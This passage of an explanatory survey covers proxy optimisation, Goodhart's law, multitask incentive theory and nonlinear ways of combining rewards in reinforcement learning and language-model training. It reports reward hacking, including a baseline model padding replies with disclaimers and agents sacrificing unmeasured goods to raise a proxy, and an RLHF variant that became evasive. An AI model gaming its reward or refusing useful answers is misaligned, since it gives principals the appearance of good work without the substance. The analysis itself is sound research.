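3. The agent can use the freed compute to make slightly more proofs, which raises the proxy.
4. The state with ten notes therefore did not have the highest proxy value, so the agent would not have settled there.

Step 3 requires the proxy to rise with proofs, however slowly. With a million units of compute and the objective log x + log y, the agent gives up the last ten notes even though this raises the proxy by only about 0.00002. The AI with logarithmic utility takes Earth's sunlight for the same reason.

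The proof makes no assumption about the principal's utility, so the theorem also covers a proxy that the principal does not value for its own sake, as the philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Someone who cares about health might track step counts because the two usually go together. If steps and health compete for the same resources, an agent that maximises steps will eventually drive health to its minimum. Neth suggests this as one reason correlations break down when someone optimises one of the correlated quantities.

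A referee for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that the result depends heavily on the assumptions about rising functions. Two of these assumptions matter here. If the proxy stops rising, for example because it is the smaller of x + y and 60, the agent has no reason either to take the last 40 units of compute away from notes or to leave them there. And if an omitted good helps to produce the included ones, giving some of it up may free no resources. An agent whose objective includes only proofs would still keep its processors cool, but only as far as this helps it make proofs.

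### When the loss has no limit

How much the principal loses when the agent makes no notes depends on the shape of the principal's utility, although the shape of the proxy made no difference to the number of notes. If the principal's utility is x + y + z, the principal loses nothing, because the agent's plan of 50 proofs, 50 pages and no notes is as good as any other way to use 100 units. If the utility is log(1 + x) + log(1 + y) + log(1 + z), the agent's plan gives about 7.9, while the best plan makes 33.3 of each and gives about 10.6.

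Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 identifies when the damage can be arbitrarily large. Its condition concerns the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint, ignoring the lower bounds on attributes, and give the principal a utility of at least u. This set must be compact (closed and bounded) for every u. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either violate the cost constraint or push the principal's utility below u. Under this condition, for any u and any proxy that omits an attribute, fully optimising the proxy reduces the principal's utility to u or lower, provided the lower bound on an omitted attribute is low enough.

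To see why, consider the set of states that give the principal at least u. This set is closed and bounded, so one of its states has the highest proxy value in the set. From that state, the agent can slightly reduce an omitted attribute, if that attribute is above its lower bound, and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. The feasible state with the highest proxy value must therefore lie outside the set, where the principal gets less than u.

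An example with invented functions shows the effects of the lower bound and the principal's utility. Suppose there are two attributes, x and y, with x + y ≤ 10, and the proxy is x. The value of y can be negative, which represents damage. One principal has utility x + y, and another has utility 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y), which has diminishing returns to each attribute.

| Lower bound on y | Agent's choice of (x, y) | Utility x + y | Utility 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y) |
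|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0) | 10 | about 1.0 |
| −1 | (11, −1) | 10 | about −0.7 |
| −5 | (15, −5) | 10 | about −146 |
| −10 | (20, −10) | 10 | about −22,000 |

The linear principal loses nothing, because an extra unit of x makes up for each lost unit of y. The principal with diminishing returns could have had a utility of almost 2 at (5, 5). As the agent trades away more y for x, each unit of x gained is worth less to this principal and each unit of y lost is worth more. Diminishing returns in the principal's utility therefore increase the loss from leaving y out of the agent's objective.

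Proposition 1 in the same paper generalises the example. Define an attribute's sensitivity as its marginal utility to the principal divided by its marginal cost, which is the extra utility from one more unit of resources spent on it. Compactness holds if three conditions are met:

- Each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and it approaches zero.
- Utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
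- No attribute's marginal cost ever drops below some fixed positive number.

Sensitivity can fall because marginal utility falls or because marginal cost rises. An incomplete proxy can therefore harm even a principal with linear utility, if the marginal cost of each attribute rises as the agent increases it. The NeurIPS referee thought the paper would be clearer if it assumed linear utility and rising marginal costs throughout.

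Theorem 2 also has a converse. If compactness fails, there is some incomplete proxy that the agent can optimise fully while the principal's utility keeps returning to a fixed level. But other proxies may still do harm. In Neth's example, the principal has utility x + 2y under the constraint x + y ≤ 5, and compactness fails. With lower bounds of zero, an agent that maximises y gives the principal a utility of 10, the maximum, while one that maximises x gives only 5.

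### A recommender system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their utility is the sum of these four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100. This constraint represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

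The best state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, an agent that maximises revenue plus engagement sets those two to about 7.07 each and the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1. The proxy log(revenue) + log(engagement) leads to the same state. The total would be 10 with one attribute in the proxy and about 17.3 with three.

Whether 14.1 is an improvement depends on where the system started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine it starting with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high. Suppose these two each start at 6, and revenue and engagement each start at 2. The table shows one path the agent could take.

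| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Designers' utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.40 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the agent uses spare capacity, and everyone gains. Then it starts to trade diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement, which also helps the designers until all four attributes are equal. After that, each step lowers the designers' utility. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers their utility by almost 1.9.

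Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute the decline in this example to Theorem 2, but the example does not meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that raising any attribute always uses more capacity. In the example, capacity use depends on the square of each attribute, which falls as the attribute rises from −3 to −2. Even if the lower bounds were −10 instead of zero, the agent would leave diversity and well-being at zero, because negative values also use up capacity. The designers' utility therefore never falls below 14.1, however low the bounds are, and the unlimited losses of Theorem 2 do not occur. The example is still good evidence that optimising a proxy can help at first and hurt later.

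### Worse than before, or only worse than the best

Neth argues that compactness is too weak a condition for deciding when a proxy does harm, because it guarantees harm only if some lower bound is low enough. In his example, which satisfies compactness, utility is x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither attribute can go below zero. An agent that maximises x pushes y down to zero and x up to about 4.25, which is then also the principal's utility. This is a loss for a principal who started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a small gain for one who started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. If y could drop to −3, the principal would end with a utility of about 1.3 and lose from either starting point.

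Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. Every feasible state then gives the principal at least that much utility, and the set of feasible states isn't compact because it extends downward without limit. But an incomplete proxy can do harm even when utility is bounded below. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states the same way. An agent that maximises x still takes the principal from (3, 3) to a state the principal ranks lower, although utility now falls only from 0.998 to 0.986. The model has no uncertainty, so the ranking alone determines whether the principal ends up worse off. Compactness can't be the right test for this, because it holds for x + y and fails for the bounded function, although it may still be useful for measuring the size of a loss.

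Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that is best for the principal, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse for the principal than the start.

By Theorem 1, the agent settles on a state where every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Under Minimal Balance, this state is never the principal's best, and under Actual Balance it is worse than the starting point. In Neth's example, the principal's best state is about (3.32, 3.32), so Minimal Balance holds wherever the principal begins. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), which gives the principal more utility than any state with y at zero (at most 4.25), but it fails from (2, 2).

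Minimal Balance is hard to reject if the omitted attributes matter at all. Neth compares the attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, where a good agreement would not leave every absent party with nothing. Actual Balance is a stronger claim about the world as it is. Neth's example is a university department that measures its research by counting papers. The department may gain by publishing more papers of slightly less significance, but even a very large number of papers with no significance would be worse than what it has now.

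Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The recommender that started with a utility of 16 violates it, because a state with well-being at zero and the other three attributes at 5.77 gives the designers 17.3. The agent still lowers their utility to 14.1, because it drives both diversity and well-being to zero. The condition would cover this case if it compared the starting state with states where all the omitted attributes are at their minimum.

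Neth defines two kinds of proxy loss. Ideal proxy loss is the principal's best possible utility minus the utility that proxy optimisation produces. Actual proxy loss replaces the best possible utility with the principal's starting utility. In his example, the ideal loss is about 2.4, and the actual loss is 1.75 if the principal starts at (3, 3) and −0.25 if they start at (2, 2). The ideal loss is also the most utility that a principal should give up to discover the true utility function and have the agent maximise it instead. In the recommender example, the ideal loss falls from 10 with one measured attribute to 5.9 with two and 2.7 with three, so measuring the second attribute is worth more than measuring the third or fourth.

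The principal's losses can be large even when their utility has a floor. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that maximise a fixed proxy defined over outcomes, while the true reward always lies between −1 and 1. They use two benchmarks. One is a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world, such as a robot with random controls, which falls over. The other is a very capable agent that rearranges the world to suit a goal unrelated to the true one. In the cases they have in mind, the first leaves the world roughly as good as it was, and the second brings the true reward close to zero. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed proxy ends up below a safety threshold between these benchmarks, unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Like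 Actual Balance, this conclusion depends on the present being much better than most of the states an optimiser could bring about.

### How often the true reward falls

None of these results shows how fast the decline happens. An agent that stops early, or lacks the power to change the world much, may never reach the point where further optimisation does harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tested how often optimising a proxy first raises and then lowers the true reward in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For each environment, they drew a true reward and another reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. They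 optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward.

The true reward dropped as pressure increased in 19.3% of the experiments, so an imperfect proxy often causes no drop. The percentage depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards and is not an estimate for real systems. Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies, theirs were blended rewards, which usually give some weight to everything that counts toward the true reward but get the weights wrong.

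The explanation uses the polytope of long-run frequencies, on which every fixed reward is a linear function. Inside the polytope, the agent can move straight in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, the true reward rises too. When the agent reaches a wall, it has to move along it, which may lower the true reward. The true reward can therefore rise and then fall even when both rewards are linear and the walls are flat.

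### Holding the rest fixed or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the agent to change any attribute outside the proxy. If the proxy values the included attributes as the principal does when the others stay at their starting levels, any gain in the proxy is then a gain for the principal. With diversity and well-being fixed at 6, the recommender can raise revenue and engagement only to 3.74 each, but its designers end with a utility of 19.5 instead of 14.1.

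The rule is hard to apply because the omitted attributes are often ones that nobody can measure. It can also have perverse effects in a world that changes on its own. Another NeurIPS referee pointed out that if the height of a growing tree is one of the fixed attributes, the agent would have to keep cutting the tree back.

The other remedy is to let the principal replace the proxy from time to time or switch the agent off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because an agent could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the principal reacts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which reduces an omitted attribute only as far as doing so helps raise the proxy. The principal should then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity. In the recommender example, an attribute at level s has sensitivity 1/(2s), so the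 scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. At the start these are revenue and engagement, so the designers chose the right proxy. Once revenue and engagement pass 5, the designers should switch to diversity and well-being. An improvement can be guaranteed only if the agent also changes the world slowly compared with how fast the principal reacts.

Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. If each new proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others fixed, the process converges to the best state for the principal. The result again requires compactness, as well as smooth functions, a utility function without increasing returns and a convex cost function.

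Neth objects that these requirements defeat the purpose of a proxy. The principal would need to measure every attribute at some point and know how true utility responds to each one in each state. A principal with all this information could have the agent maximise true utility instead.

He prefers a more modest version, in which the principal lets the agent optimise the best available proxy, stops it when things get worse and then looks for a better proxy. The principal only needs to know whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell. Harm may appear late, and a natural disaster or a hostile actor could lower utility while the agent is doing good. The agent must also accept being switched off. In the recommender example, if designers notice the decline immediately, they keep a utility of about 20, but if they notice only when diversity and well-being are down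 to 1, utility is back at its starting value of 16.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that works without observing the true reward, given an upper limit on the angle between the true reward and the proxy. The agent stops when the proxy gains so little relative to the change in the agent's behaviour that some reward within that angle might be falling. The rule prevented a drop in the true reward in all their experiments, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee does not hold if the true reward lies outside the assumed angle.

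### Workers with tasks that nobody measures

Economists studied incomplete objectives in employment contracts long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach what the tests cover, and argued that a fixed salary would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right even if the test scores are accurate.

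Their main example is a building contractor. Suppose the contractor is content to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage, and the value of a day's work is √(t₁t₂), where t₁ is the hours spent on care, which nobody can measure, and t₂ is the hours spent on finishing quickly, which the owner can measure. Under a fixed wage, the owner asks for four hours of each and gets a value of 4. If the owner adds any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor spends all eight hours on speed, and the value drops to zero. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

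The contractor jumps to a corner because an hour of care tires him exactly as much as an hour of speed. In the general model, tasks can also interfere with each other less than this, or even help each other. If the worker does not mind risk and does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate for the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the marginal benefits of measured and unmeasured effort to the employer. C₁₂ is the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of unmeasured effort rises with that effort. If both benefits and C₂₂ equal 1, the best rate is 0.5 when C₁₂ is 0.5, 1 when the tasks are independent, and 1.5 when C₁₂ is −0.5. In the last case, measured effort makes unmeasured effort easier, so the employer should reward measured effort more than its direct benefit alone would justify.

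Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider remedies that don't change the pay formula. Instead of paying for the unmeasured task, an employer can forbid activities that compete with it. The employer can also split the work, giving one employee the easily measured tasks and strong incentives, and another employee the remaining tasks and weak incentives. Similarly, a developer could assign proofs and notes to separate agents with separate compute budgets, so that the agent making proofs could not take compute from the notes. The developer would still need a way to get good notes from the other agent.

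A fixed wage works for the contractor because he is willing to do some work without a bonus and to follow the owner's wishes when he has no reason to prefer one task over another. An agent that cares only about a proxy is not willing to do either. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an intermediate case, an AI agent that responds partly to its evaluation and partly to the principal's goals.

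Suppose the principal values two qualities equally, but the evaluation covers only one of them. Nine tenths of the agent's motivation comes from the evaluation and the rest from what the principal values. The measured quality has a weight of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 in the agent's choices, and the unmeasured one has a weight of 0.1. If e units of effort produce √e of a quality, an agent with 100 units puts about 99 into the measured quality and about 1 into the unmeasured one. The principal gets a total of about 10.9, compared with 10 from an agent that cares only about its evaluation and 14.1 from an even split.

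That single unit of effort depends on the first Inada condition, which √e meets because its marginal return grows without limit as effort approaches zero. If e units of effort produce log(1 + e) instead, an agent with nine units or fewer puts none into the unmeasured quality, while an agent with 100 units puts in about 8.3. An agent with a weak concern for the principal's goals may therefore act on it only when it has enough resources.

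Wang and Huang argue that omissions will multiply as agents use more tools, because pairs of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every tool and every pair of tools adds one quality to check, ten tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who can make five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. The arithmetic is right, but it counts every quality equally, and most pairs of tools may matter very little. Wang and Huang also acknowledge that effort on measured qualities can improve unmeasured ones.

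A single overall score leaves a quality out only if it does not respond to that quality. The principal's utility is a single number, and an agent that maximised it would neglect nothing of value. They also argue that a single score can't solve the problem because it compresses every quality into one number, but compression alone doesn't leave any quality out.

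## Combining several objectives in one reward

Developers often give an agent several rewards, either because they want several things or because they don't know which reward is correct. They usually combine the rewards in a weighted sum. Because this sum is linear in each reward, an agent that maximises it tends to serve one reward and neglect the rest, even when the rewards together cover everything the principal cares about.

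In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) defends this behaviour in a simple case. Each turn, a robot can stay where it is or move one step along a row of three squares. One candidate reward gives 1 for each turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 for each turn on the right. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to the left reward being correct and can't find out more. A turn on the left is worth 0.501 in expectation and a turn on the right 0.499, so the robot goes left and stays there. A tiny difference in probability has made the other reward irrelevant, which looks like a clear case of Goodhart's law.

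Armstrong argues that the policy is nevertheless optimal, given the robot's beliefs. Suppose one person wants the robot to spend its turns on the left and another wants it to spend them on the right. Neither knows yet which reward the robot will consider more likely, and the chances are even. If the robot always serves the likelier reward for 100 turns, each person can expect about 50 turns. If it moves back and forth, each gets fewer than 50, because it wastes turns on the middle square. Both should therefore prefer the one-sided policy in advance, although one of them will regret it once the probabilities are known.

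The agreement depends on both people being risk-neutral about the number of turns they get. If one of them values n turns at √n, an even chance of 100 turns or none is worth 5 to that person, while 49 turns for certain are worth 7. That person would want the robot to divide its time.

### What the robot doesn't know

According to Armstrong, the one-sided policy looks wrong because we know things about our own goals that the robot doesn't, such as that they have diminishing returns. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, the robot has 100 turns, and travel takes no time. With diminishing returns, the robot divides its turns so that the last turn on each square adds the same expected reward. If reward grows as √n, where n is the number of turns on a square, then 0.6/√x = 0.4/√y, where x and y are the turns spent on the left and right. The robot therefore spends 2.25 times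 as many turns on the left as on the right.

| Reward for n turns on a square | Turns on left : right |
|---|---|
| n | 100 : 0 |
| Armstrong's weakly curved reward | about 86 : 14 |
| √n | about 69 : 31 |
| log n | 60 : 40 |

In the second row, a square where the robot has already spent n turns gives a reward of 1/(1 + log n) for the next turn. Armstrong points out that under this reward the robot keeps returning to both squares forever, whatever positive probabilities it gives them. But the reward diminishes so slowly that the less likely square gets a shrinking share of the robot's time. Over a million turns, the robot would spend only about 0.7% of them on the right square. Returning forever is therefore a weak guarantee, and how evenly the robot divides its time depends on how fast the reward diminishes.

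Armstrong also describes problems that curvature doesn't solve. The correct reward may be complicated, and a learning process that favours simple explanations will then give it too low a probability or leave it off the list of candidates. A reward left off the list gets no weight under any of the four rules in the table, like the notes that the agent's objective omitted in the previous section.

Another problem is that the robot's choice depends on the units of each reward. If the right-hand reward gave 2 per turn instead of 1, a turn on the right would be worth 0.8 in expectation and the robot would go right, although it still considers that reward less likely. Armstrong recommends rescaling all candidates to a common range, but admits that every standard method of doing so introduces some distortion. The logarithmic rule avoids the problem of units and keeps the split at 60:40, because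 doubling a reward inside a logarithm only adds a constant.

A further objection in the comments was that the exact shape of the diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that averaging over several possible shapes lets the slowest-diminishing one dominate. If the robot thinks n and log n are equally likely, then after 100 turns the next turn adds 0.5 to the average through n but only 0.005 through log n. The reply was to rescale these candidates too. That helps within the range chosen for the rescaling, but if both candidates are scaled to equal 1 at 100 turns, the linear one still dominates at larger totals.

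The argument also assumes that the robot can't learn which reward is correct. Armstrong agrees that things go wrong if a robot that can learn acts as though it can't. With linear rewards and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the robot's expected reward over 100 turns is 60 if it goes left immediately. If it could learn the correct reward for certain, it should spend up to 40 turns doing so.

In a companion post, *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong asks how much a single extra fact would help an agent that knows a proxy but not how the true objective differs from it. If every possible error is as likely as its exact opposite, the errors cancel and the agent simply maximises the proxy. Suppose the agent also learns that fully maximising the proxy would leave the true objective worse off than a default policy. This rules out more errors on one side than on the other, so they no longer cancel, and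 the agent no longer simply maximises the proxy. A commenter replied that the agent might just find another policy that scores almost as well on the proxy and does similar harm. Armstrong conceded that one fact can't help much by itself.

### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

So far the robot could serve only one reward at a time, but Armstrong also considers squares that serve both. One gives 0.7 under the left reward and 0.5 under the right, and another gives 0.5 and 0.7. If the left reward has probability 0.6 and the right has 0.4, the first mixed square has an expected value of 0.62, compared with 0.6 for the left square, so the robot chooses a compromise even though its rewards are linear.

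A diagram with the left reward on the horizontal axis and the right reward on the vertical axis shows when this happens. The left square is at (1, 0) and the right square is at (0, 1). A straight line joins them through (0.5, 0.5), and the two mixed squares lie beyond it. If a ruler with its slope set by the weights slides away from the origin without turning, the last point it touches has the highest weighted sum. That point is (0.7, 0.5) when the left reward has a weight of 0.6, and (1, 0) when its weight is above 0.625.

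If a single square that scores 0.4 under each reward replaces the two mixed squares, it is still efficient, meaning that no other square scores more under one reward without scoring less under the other. Economists and engineers call the set of efficient options the Pareto frontier, and here it bends inward because (0.4, 0.4) lies below the line between the two ends. The compromise scores 0.4 whatever the weights, while the better end always scores at least 0.5, so no weighting selects the compromise. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives the general result that fixed weights can never select a point on an inward-bending part of the frontier.

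According to one commenter on Armstrong's post, the robot's behaviour depends on the shape of the frontier. If the frontier bulges outward, the robot goes to an extreme only when it strongly favours one reward. If the frontier is flat or bends inward, moderate beliefs are enough to send it to an extreme, and changing the units only moves the point at which it switches from one extreme to the other.

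An agent that can randomise can avoid the inward bend by flipping a coin between the left and right squares, which gives it an average of 0.5 under each reward instead of 0.4. This agrees with the earlier result that long-run frequencies form a polytope, whose boundary never bends inward. However, a medical assistant that gives useful but dangerous answers half the time and safe but useless ones the other half may have good averages without ever giving a good answer. Inward bends therefore matter most when each individual result has to be acceptable. *Dynamic Reward Weighting* argues that inward bends also arise in practice because a network's parameters affect its rewards in complicated ways. Its method changes the weights during training to reach compromises that fixed weights would miss.

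### Rules that favour the lowest score

Other ways of combining the two rewards do select the compromise.

| Rule | Left square (1, 0) | Mixed square (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sum of square roots | 1 | about 1.26 |
| Product | 0 | 0.16 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.4 |

The last rule is maximin, under which the agent maximises its lowest score. *Projection Optimization* (2025) studies a family of rules that runs from the plain sum to maximin. The family has the same form as the CES function, with p in place of k, so p = 1 gives the sum. With equal weights, the agent picks the mixed square only if p is below about 0.76, so slight curvature isn't enough here either.

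Linear sums have a practical advantage, which helps explain their popularity. If a developer fine-tunes one language model for each reward, with the same KL penalty each time, they can compute the best model for any weighted sum directly from those models by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescaling. *Projection Optimization* points out that this shortcut fails for curved rules, and develops an algorithm that handles them.

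Maximin can give up a large gain on one reward for a tiny gain on another. For example, it ranks scores of 0.41 and 0.41 above scores of 0.4 and 0.9. With many objectives, it can also stop an agent from acting at all, because if every available action harms at least one objective, doing nothing has the highest minimum. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) call this decision paralysis in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*. They suggest that the agent ask a person for help when the curved rule vetoes the action that a linear sum would choose and no other plan is available.

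Their own rule is a softer version of maximin. It transforms each score x before adding them up:

f(x) = log(1 + x) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

With scores of 20 and −3, a plain sum gives 17. The transformed scores are about 3.0 and −19.1, which add up to about −16, so the agent would prefer to do nothing. Large losses count for far more than large gains, but further gains always add to the total.

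Smith and colleagues tested the rule on small grid worlds where the agent had a task reward and a safety reward. It had to deliver bottles without leaving any on the floor, push a box out of the way without trapping it in a corner, or pass through doors and close them behind it. The table shows how the trained agents scored on a measure that was hidden from them. The threshold rule, which Peter Vamplew and colleagues designed, first makes the agent reach a set level of safety and then lets it pursue the task.

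| Task | Equal-weight sum | Curved rule | Threshold rule | Sum with safety × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Box | −4.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The curved rule beat the equal-weight sum on three tasks but did badly on the box task. The last column shows that a linear sum with a large enough weight on safety did as well as any other rule, or almost as well, which weakens the case for curvature. The problem in these tasks was the choice of weights rather than linearity. However, a developer may not know the correct weight in advance, and a factor of 10 was too small for the box task.

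In a different experiment, the agent had to keep up its supplies of food and drink, which were on different squares. Each step on the food square added 0.1 food and used up 0.09 drink, and each step on the drink square added 0.02 drink and used up 0.018 food. The linear agent settled on one resource and stayed there. Other weights might have led it to choose the other resource, but no fixed weights would make it alternate between the two, except at an exact tie. The agent with the curved rule spent about 57% of its time on drink, 11% on food and the rest in between, and kept both supplies from running down.

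The exact shape of the curve also mattered. Smith and colleagues added a square with gold, which the agent could collect without limit, and compared their logarithmic rule with an older one that caps the benefit of extra gold. When each step on the gold square yielded 1.6, the agent with the logarithmic rule spent about 258 of its last 5,000 steps there, while the agent with the capped rule spent 40.

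An agent's behaviour also depends on whether the developer applies the curve to its estimate of total future reward or to the reward at each step. An earlier version of the study, *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (2021), tested both. Agents using the curved rule learned the breakable bottles task faster than agents using the threshold rule when they transformed the estimated totals, but not when they transformed each step's reward. If an agent transforms small penalties one at a time, even a long series of them never reaches the steep part of the curve.

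### An Inada-inspired reward for language models

Developers face the same choice when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train reward models to score replies, using people's comparisons between replies, and then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. If one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores harmlessness, developers commonly add or average the two scores. A very helpful but dangerous reply can then get the same combined score as a moderately helpful and safe one.

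Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, propose to transform individual scores before adding them. They take their inspiration from the Inada conditions, under which a good matters most when it is scarcest. For a score r, the transformation is

- u(r − t + 1) if r is above the threshold t
- b × (r − t) if r is at or below it

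where u is the utility function with constant relative risk aversion γ, and b sets how heavily the developer penalises low scores. With γ = 0, b = 1 and t = 0, the score stays as it was.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and also built both reward models from it. They transformed only the harmlessness score, with γ = 1, b = 2 and t = 0, so a positive score r became log(1 + r) and a negative one became 2r. Suppose one reply scores 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for each. Without the transformation, both replies total 2. With it, the first totals −1 and the second about 1.7.

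The transformation doesn't meet the first Inada condition, because the marginal value of harmlessness below the threshold stays at 2 instead of rising without limit. A gain of more than two points in helpfulness therefore outweighs a loss of one point in harmlessness, however dangerous the reply already is.

A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, then compared the replies of the transformed model with those of a baseline trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the transformed model won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. Because 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, it won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%.

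To find out which part of the transformation mattered, the researchers removed one part at a time.

| Version | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformation | 75% | 52% | 63.5% |
| No curvature above the threshold (γ = 0) | 65% | 60% | 62.5% |
| No extra penalty below it (b = 1) | 88% | 7% | 47.5% |

Removing the curvature made the model somewhat less harmless and somewhat more helpful, and lowered the average, which the researchers had used to choose the settings, by only one percentage point. If each tie counts as half a win, the version without curvature is slightly ahead, at 58% to 56.5%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call these changes modest. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the kink at the threshold, and the experiment is weak evidence that diminishing returns themselves help.

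Without the extra penalty, the model often evaded questions. On helpfulness, it won only about 4% of all comparisons, tied in 45% and lost about 51%. This is surprising because harmful replies lose less reward without the penalty, so we might expect a more helpful and less careful model. The formula alone doesn't explain the evasion, which suggests that both the path of training and the shape of the reward affected the results.

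The baseline is also easy to beat. When a user asked for more ideas about what makes up a culture, the baseline model replied with pleasantries, a smiley and a string of medical disclaimers. The researchers see this as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scores instead of improving its replies. The baseline gave the two scores equal weight, so a plain sum with more weight on harmlessness might have done as well, as it did in the grid worlds.

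Unlike a plain sum, a curved transformation also requires reward models with a meaningful zero point. Comparisons between two replies reveal only the difference between their scores, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score doesn't change how a plain sum ranks replies, but with a curved transformation it moves replies across the threshold. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest further research on how to choose the threshold, and say that their results may not hold for much larger models.

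### Other recent attempts

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, train a small language model to balance the user's welfare U against its own "welfare" L, a score that includes answer quality, length and the quality of its reasoning about the exchange. The reward is √(U × L), the Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights. It falls to zero if either score is zero, and gains in the lower score count for more. Welfare rose by 7.2% over the baselines on the four datasets used in training. This is weak evidence that the function is a good one, because welfare was measured with the same function the model learned to maximise. A rise of 11.3% in users' satisfaction ratings is better evidence for the method as a whole.

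The curve in *GTAlign* protects only the balance between U and L, and each of these is a weighted sum. Answer quality makes up 50% of U and 40% of L, and the rest comes from things like brevity and correct format. If every component runs from 0 to 1, a worthless answer with full marks for everything else scores about 0.55, while a perfect answer with no marks for anything else scores about 0.45. A developer who wants to prevent high marks on some components from making up for low marks on others has to apply the curve to the components themselves.

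*C-MORAL* (2026) trained language models to modify molecules so that several properties improved at once. With a plain average of the scores, the model improved the easy properties while others got worse, and it preserved too little of the original molecule's core structure. Non-linear rules for combining the scores kept all the properties within safe limits over 300 training steps.

*GraphAllocBench* (2026) compared several rules on resource allocation problems whose frontiers bend strongly inward. The most reliable was a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff rule, which minimises the largest shortfall from an ideal point. If the ideal is (1, 1), the left square falls short by 1 on one reward and the mixed square by 0.6 on both, so the agent picks the mixed square. The rule requires the ideal point, which the agent usually has to estimate as it learns.

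Curved rules can also fail in training. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests several that could in principle reach inward-bending parts of the frontier, including one that puts more weight on whichever objective is doing worst, and reports failures in practice. One variant made the training signal so noisy that the algorithm's usual limit on the size of each update couldn't control the noise.

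The objectives can also belong to different people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that training one reward model on everyone's pooled judgements combines their preferences by a rule that nobody explicitly chose. Alternatives such as MaxMin-RLHF, which applies maximin to groups of people, make the rule explicit, but the survey cautions that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

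Suppose 90 users want short answers and 10 want detailed ones, and the model can't tell them apart. Each user's satisfaction is the share of answers in their preferred style. Maximising the sum of satisfaction gives short answers every time. Maximising the sum of its logarithms gives detailed answers 10% of the time. Maximising the lowest satisfaction (maximin) gives detailed answers 50% of the time, and would still do so if only one user wanted them.

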